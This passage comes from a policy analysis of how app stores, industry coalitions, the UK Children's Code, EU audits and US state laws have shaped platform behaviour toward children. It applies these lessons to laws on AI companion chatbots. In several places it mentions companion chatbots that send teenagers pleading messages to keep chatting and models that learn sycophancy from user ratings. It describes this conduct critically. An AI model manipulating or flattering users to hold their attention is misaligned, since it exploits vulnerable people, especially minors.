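In Kollnig and colleagues' sample, 22.2 per cent of apps declared that they collected no data, but 80.2 per cent of those apps contained at least one tracking library. That second figure somewhat overstates the problem, because an app may never activate a library and the count includes one of Apple's own. There is firmer evidence in the fact that 68.6 per cent of these apps sent data to a known tracking domain the first time they started.

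That amounts to about 15 per cent of the apps in the sample. Another study, which *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarises, recorded the traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps and found that 16 per cent sent data they had not declared. The two studies counted different things, but both suggest that roughly one app in six had a materially false label. Comparing labels with privacy policies gives much higher figures. In one comparison, 88.0 per cent of the apps that had both showed possible discrepancies. However, lawyers often draft privacy policies broadly, so a mismatch does not prove that the label is wrong.

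*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data. A developer that reports its data collection accurately may therefore lose users to a rival that collects the same data but leaves it off the label. A common rule should remove this dilemma, but one that relies on unchecked statements recreates it.

Some false labels are honest mistakes, because developers often don't know what the libraries in their apps collect. Similarly, a small operator may not know how a rented language model will behave after 200 messages. Stores could catch many of these errors themselves. *Lalaine* (2022) checked the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps against their code and data flows, and Kollnig and colleagues recommend that Apple use automated code analysis more.

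### Automated tests of children's apps

In 2018, Irwin Reyes and colleagues showed that outsiders could do this kind of testing on a large scale. They tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for compliance with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law that requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The apps came from Google's programme for family apps, which required developers to affirm that they complied with the act.

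The researchers installed each app on a phone with a modified version of Android that logged what data the app read and where it sent that data. Software then tapped the screen at random. Random taps cannot provide verifiable parental consent, so any personal data an app sent was sent without that consent.

About 57 per cent of the apps were potentially violating COPPA, mostly because of third-party libraries. Many of these libraries had settings for children's apps that developers had not used or had set incorrectly. Nineteen per cent of the apps sent personal data through libraries whose own terms prohibited their use in children's apps.

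Android also offered an advertising identifier that users could reset, and Google's policy discouraged developers from combining it with permanent ones. Of the 3,454 apps that shared the resettable identifier, 66 per cent also sent a permanent one, which made resetting pointless. Apple's block on the IDFA did not fail this way in Kollnig's tests, because it did not depend on developers' cooperation.

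Google has since moved towards technical enforcement. In 2019 it restricted which libraries could serve ads in children's apps, and Android 10 cut off ordinary apps' access to several permanent device identifiers. Regulators amended the federal children's privacy rule in 2025. Compliance is still incomplete, but the extent is hard to measure. *On the conformance of Android applications with children's data protection regulations* (2023) examined 91 apps and found that a significant number, including some designed for children, still did not comply. This result can't be compared directly with Reyes's 57 per cent because the sample was small and the set of rules was different.

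The 2018 tests also helped start enforcement. That September, New Mexico's attorney general sued Tiny Lab, a maker of children's games, along with Google and several advertising companies. Google removed Tiny Lab's apps from its store.

### Age ratings and parental consent

App age ratings also rely on self-declaration. Developers answer a questionnaire about content such as violence and sexual material, and the store converts the answers into a rating. Megan Garcia, whose son died in February 2024, alleged in her complaint that Character.AI was rated 12+ on Apple's store until the middle of that year, when the rating changed to 17+.

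In 2025, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and told developers to consider what a chatbot in their app might output. But a questionnaire about content still measures little about emotional dependence, so a companion that never mentions sex or violence could get a low rating even if it sends a 13-year-old pleading messages every night.

Ratings have also had little effect unless parents turned on the phone's controls. App-store accountability acts are meant to change that by requiring stores to determine a user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Utah passed the first in March 2025. Under the act as passed, the stores' main duties were to begin in May 2026, and families could sue from 31 December 2026. Louisiana's act, passed a few months later, was to take effect on 1 July 2026.

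Texas's act has gone furthest in the courts. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused that order in May 2026, saying the state would probably win its appeal (Law360, *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). In July, the Supreme Court left the act in force during the litigation (Cobler and Nguyen 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). A three-judge panel heard arguments in August. Sellers (2026) says in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that the outcome may depend on how app stores are legally defined.

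Such an act reaches every app in the store, including small companion apps that no attorney general has heard of. California's age signal has the same reach but does not require a parent to approve each download. The Texas approach regulates children's access to apps, but not how a chatbot behaves afterwards. If parents approve two companion apps, the one that pleads with children to stay still has an advantage over the one that doesn't.

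### Why a store cannot do the same for conversations

Apple could enforce ATT because the identifier came from the operating system, which could withhold it. A companion's reply comes from the operator's server, usually encrypted, and the operating system has no comparable way to block a manipulative sentence. Umeng's identifier was outside Apple's control for the same reason. Store reviewers can chat with a companion before approving it, but the operator can later change the model or its instructions on the server without submitting a new version.

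Some of the duties in Adam's Law involve the phone itself. Apple and Google already let parents block an app's notifications and limit its daily use. If the two companies made those limits the default for children's companion apps, a developer could not quietly leave them out, and its rivals would not need an audit to confirm that the limits were in place.

Teenagers can also reach many chatbots through a web browser, where a store's conditions do not apply. Removing an app hurts its developer less if users can continue their conversations on its website. In the European Union, developers can also distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store, under terms that Apple (2026) revised in August after a dispute with the European Commission. The operating system can still block those apps, but the threat of removal from the App Store is weaker.

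The companies that run app stores may also not want to be strict. Apple often takes a commission on payments made inside apps but generally gets no share of their advertising revenue, according to PPC Land. Restricting tracking therefore cost Apple little directly, but a companion app that keeps its subscribers attached may earn it money every month. Google has a different conflict of interest because it makes the Gemini chatbot. If it banned apps that encourage emotional dependence, it would have to judge whether its own product and its competitors' complied.

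App stores could be most useful with the small developers that state officials struggle to reach. A store could, for example, require every companion app to link to a published crisis protocol and remove any app that doesn't. An overseas developer might ignore a letter from Oregon's attorney general, but losing its listings in both stores would be much harder to ignore.

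## Earlier coordination in social-media regulation

An app store can threaten to remove a small developer's app, but that threat is much less credible against Facebook or TikTok. Other efforts to make the largest social-media platforms behave alike have come from the companies, which pooled information voluntarily, and from governments. Britain set design standards for services that children use, the European Union required yearly audits, and American states passed laws on age checks and addictive feeds that the companies are still fighting in court.

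### Sharing fingerprints of harmful posts

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are short codes that software computes from an image or video. When one member removes a terrorist video, it can add its hash to the database, and the others can check their uploads against it without exchanging the video. The forum later became an independent organisation and grew to more than 30 members, including Amazon, Dropbox and Pinterest.

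The forum's members share the means of detection, but each company decides for itself what to do about a match. Outsiders can read the forum's published totals and categories, but they cannot inspect the database. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in 2020. If one company wrongly labels a news report as propaganda, the mistake can spread to every member, and outsiders cannot see where it began.

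The Mental Health Coalition launched Thrive in September 2024 with Meta, Snap and TikTok. The companies share hashes of posts that show or encourage suicide or self-harm, but no details about the people who posted them. YouTube and X were not among the founding members.

Neither scheme requires a company to give up much profit. A platform gains little from hosting an execution video, and the database saves it work, so the members don't face a dilemma like that of two companion apps that both urge teenagers to keep chatting. The schemes did not restrict the platforms' feeds and notifications, which do earn money.

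Unwanted users can still move to platforms outside such efforts. Maura Conway and colleagues found in 2017 that Twitter's suspensions had badly disrupted Islamic State supporters there, and that many had moved to Telegram. Most of them moved before the shared database could have had much effect, but a database that Telegram did not use would have done little to stop them.

Hashes would not work for a chatbot's replies, because they identify copies and a chatbot writes a new reply every time. Even a single video can require many hashes. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook added more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video to the database because people kept editing it. Chatbot operators could instead share the kinds of message that their suicide detectors missed, or test conversations that led a chatbot to encourage self-harm. This would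 probably carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to drop a popular feature, since each company could still design its product as it liked.

### Britain's Children's Code

The Children's Code, which Britain's data-protection regulator began to apply in full in September 2021, covers features that make money. It sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Several set defaults, requiring that a child's privacy settings start high and that location tracking and profiling start switched off unless the service has a compelling reason to do otherwise.

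In the two months before the deadline, Instagram made new accounts for younger teenagers private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending them push notifications late in the evening. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the regulator, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy announced by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, including 42 in 2021, the most in any year.

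The timing suggests that the code mattered, and three rivals making changes within about three weeks looks more like coordination than anything the chatbot companies have done so far. But American senators were pressing the same companies about children that summer, and other European rules were coming into force. Companies also made many of the changes worldwide, which extended the code's influence but left researchers with no unaffected teenagers to compare with British ones. Counting announcements also gives a new help page the same weight as a private-by-default account, and doesn't show whether children were better off.

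The regulator can check defaults with test accounts. In 2024, three years after the code took effect, it reviewed 34 social-media and video-sharing services by signing up as children of different ages, and it asked 11 of them to explain or improve their practices. It is unknown whether those 11 gained users from stricter rivals. At least one service chose to leave Britain. The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British visitors in September 2025, after the regulator told its owner that it intended to impose a fine.

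The code is a useful model for chatbot rules because its defaults are specific. A rule that autoplay must be off by default leaves rivals little to interpret, and any of them can check compliance in a minute. The one-hour session limit in Adam's Law is similarly specific, but the law's ban on disproportionate flattery is harder to interpret and check.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act relies much more on procedure. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including those to minors, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Every year they must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance with the act, and publish the results. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

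Auditors grade each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. Many of the first reports had a negative overall opinion even though the platform passed most of the individual tests. Problem areas included the public advertisement archives that platforms must maintain and the explanations they owe users whose posts they remove.

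The overall opinion is a poor guide to how rivals compare, because failing a single obligation makes it negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 98 per cent chance of passing each one would pass them all only 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Nearly two-thirds of such careful platforms would therefore receive a negative opinion, as would a platform that failed 20 obligations. A competitor would have to read the individual grades to tell them apart.

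Critics have objected more to the auditors' methods. The act does not define terms such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", so several auditors judged a platform by its own definitions. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion may explain why and leave the matter open. Some did so for obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the most contested. Such an audit can confirm that a company assessed the risk of addictive design without establishing whether the design is addictive. The audit under Adam's Law could have the same weakness.

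The Commission's own investigations have gone further. In 2024 it objected to TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations broke the act. After examining the company's internal data and documents, it concluded that TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. This is a reason to doubt that reminding chatbot users to take a break every three hours will have much effect.

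A preliminary finding is an allegation that the company can contest, and a commitment from TikTok binds only TikTok. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are not binding, but they may do more for coordination because they give every company the same recommendations, such as making minors' accounts private and turning off autoplay and push notifications by default.

Smaller services are exempt from the audits. Telegram reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU in early 2024, just under the threshold. Nobody has shown that it gained users from the exemption, but its larger rivals could learn nothing about it from the auditors' reports. The revenue threshold in Adam's Law leaves a similar gap.

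### American state laws in court

American states have tried to set uniform rules for teenagers' access to social media, often by requiring parental consent, and for the design of the product they see. Attorneys general enforce most of these laws, and platforms have challenged many of them under the First Amendment.

Courts usually ask first whether a law regulates speech because of its content. If it does, the state must pass strict scrutiny by showing that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A law that burdens speech without regard to content faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to survive. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) lists trial courts in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nebraska and Virginia that sided with challengers to limits on minors' access to social media.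 Appeals courts have recently been more favorable to the states.

| Law | Main rule for minors | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Parental consent for an account | Supreme Court allowed enforcement during the case, August 2025 |
| Florida | No accounts under 14, and parental consent at 14 and 15, on platforms with addictive features | Appeals court allowed enforcement during the appeal, November 2025 |
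| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | Appeals court rejected the challenge, June 2026; NetChoice asked for a rehearing |
| Virginia | One hour per day on each service, unless a parent changes it | Trial judge found it likely unconstitutional, 2026; on appeal |
| Arkansas | No design that a platform should know causes addiction | Trial judge blocked it, December 2025; on appeal |
| California, SB 976 | No personalised feeds without parental consent; default limits | Trial judge refused to block the feed rules, August 2026; on appeal |
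| California, AB 1709 | No "addictive" features under 16 | Google, Meta and TikTok sued, November 2026 |

The states' victories are weaker than they appear. No justice dissented when the Supreme Court left Mississippi's law in force, but Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was likely unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025). In the Ohio case, two of the three judges rejected the challenge for different reasons. One thought the law survived strict scrutiny, and the other thought NetChoice had not supplied enough evidence about the law's various applications. Mayer Brown's *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the decision would make the law enforceable, subject to the request for a rehearing.

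Several social-media laws have failed in court because of their exemptions. Virginia's law exempted services devoted to news, sports, entertainment and online shopping, and the judge concluded that the state was therefore distinguishing between topics. Chatbot laws also have exemptions, such as those for customer service and teaching tools. A court might see these as distinctions between functions rather than topics, but Mississippi's trial judge treated even "social interaction" as a kind of content. An operator could argue that a law aimed at companionship also regulates content.

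Vague rules have also fared badly in court. The Arkansas judge found the state's law likely unconstitutional because it covered any feature that a platform should know is addictive, including likes and comments, through which users express themselves. He thought the state could probably ban only infinite scroll, because a "load more" button would give users the same posts.

### California's feed law

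Rulings on California's SB 976, passed in 2024, show which kinds of default settings a court will accept. Trial judge Edward Davila blocked the law's limits on notifications at certain hours and its requirement that companies publish how many minors use their services, and the state did not appeal those points. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also blocked a default that hid the number of likes on a post. The court applied strict scrutiny because that rule suppressed specific information, and it thought the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The court upheld a default that made minors' accounts private because that setting applied regardless of what a post said.

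Under the same reasoning, the time and memory limits in Adam's Law would probably fare better than a ban on flattery, since a judge has to read a reply to know whether it flatters. But time limits can fail too. Virginia's one-hour default failed before a trial judge, while California's, which covers only time on personalised feeds, has survived so far. Adam's Law is closer to Virginia's law, which limited use of the whole platform, because it limits use of the whole chatbot. The ruling on notifications suggests that the push-notification default in Adam's Law may also be open to challenge.

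The Ninth Circuit also held that NetChoice could not argue about personalised feeds on behalf of individual members, because each company's algorithm was different. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately and had to explain their systems. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) describes how Meta's models predict whether a user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combine the predictions into a single ranking score. Outsiders rarely get evidence like this about what a product is built to do. An operator that challenged a chatbot law might likewise have to reveal how it trains its model to hold users' attention.

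Davila ruled that the companies had not shown their feeds to be expressive. Each said its feed conveyed the message that the user would find certain posts interesting, but he called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He distinguished feeds from content moderation, because people had written the rules about which posts were unacceptable, and SB 976 did not change those rules. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, criticised the ruling as harmful to the platforms' free-speech rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The Supreme Court had expressly left the question open in 2024, so the outcome of the appeal is uncertain.

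Davila also refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported, and in September the companies took that request to the Ninth Circuit. The outcome also matters more directly for chatbots, because Adam's Law borrows SB 976's standard for determining a web user's age. The Ninth Circuit has said only that it was too early to challenge that standard. The standard applies from 1 January 2027, after which a challenge would no longer be premature.

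### AB 1709 and a company already bound

Newsom signed AB 1709 on the same day as Adam's Law. The bill began as a complete ban on social media for under-16s, and the privacy group EPIC worked with legislators to turn it into a rule about design (EPIC, 2026). From January 2027, platforms may not offer under-16s infinite scroll, autoplay or personalised recommendations. Platforms may keep under-16s' accounts that don't have those features but must delete the rest. Fines can reach $50,000 per affected minor, according to *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026).

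The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the law defined an addictive feature so broadly that it would still amount to a ban (Lecher, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, 2026). The platforms made similar arguments on 4 November. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) summarises their three complaints, which rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts. Google stresses parents' right to choose, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the need to redesign its product for younger users.

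Meta's suit against AB 1709 fits poorly with the theory that companies want a common minimum. A week before the legislature passed the bill, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle states' claims that its products harm children, and to make changes similar to those in the bill, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). Under the theory, a company that must restrict itself anyway should welcome a law that also restricts TikTok and YouTube. Meta instead sued to block the law and argued that its own two-hour limit for teenagers was better.

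Meta had several possible reasons for not supporting the statute. The settlement's terms may be looser than the statute's, the fines are large, and Meta may fear that a defeat in California would encourage other states. It may also have expected TikTok and Google to win without its help, and not wanted to be the only company left under the rule. Whatever its reasons, Meta did not support a law that would bind its competitors too, even though the settlement bound only Meta.

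The lawsuits could also leave the law covering only some rivals, because each company seeks relief only for its own services. TikTok filed in a different federal district from the other two, so one judge could block the law for TikTok while another let it apply to YouTube and Instagram.

Social-media laws may also put small platforms at a disadvantage, because they have fewer resources for compliance than their larger rivals. After the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law, the social network Bluesky blocked users in the state, saying its small team lacked the resources to comply.

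AB 1709 might also increase chatbot use. If it takes effect on time, under-16s in California will find social media less absorbing from 1 January, when the six-month gap in the state's chatbot rules for minors begins. They could then move some of their time from feeds to companion apps, although nobody has measured how readily teenagers make that switch.

### A feed and a chatbot

A social-media feed ranks what other people have posted, so a state can order a platform to rank posts by date and teenagers can still find every post. A chatbot's reply has no such neutral version, because the chatbot produces the text itself rather than ranking existing posts. Rules about replies are therefore riskier in court than rules about feeds, which gives legislators a reason to regulate settings such as time and memory instead wherever they can.

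Davila's distinction could favor either the states or the developers when applied to chatbots. A model that has learned sycophancy from users' ratings looks much like the mirror he described, and on that view a state could restrict the training without restricting anyone's message. But developers also write detailed guidelines on how their models should talk, and these resemble the community standards that he thought were expressive. New York's ban on personal opinions would interfere more with these guidelines than with training on users' ratings. In the 2024 Supreme Court case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether AI might weaken the link between a company's editorial choices and the result, and the states would have a stronger case if it does.

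Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to companion-chatbot laws than to social-media laws. In July 2026 a federal appeals court found that it overrode a Texas duty to monitor and filter what minors see, according to Mealey's' *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026). But Section 230 covers information from someone else, and a chatbot's message urging a user to stay comes from the operator's own system. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a trade-off that many lawyers had assumed, in which a company that adds its own content loses some Section 230 protection but gains more under the First Amendment. The firm thinks Davila's ruling puts the First Amendment gain in doubt. If it is right, an operator could be liable for what its chatbot says and still fail to persuade a court that the chatbot's words are the company's speech.
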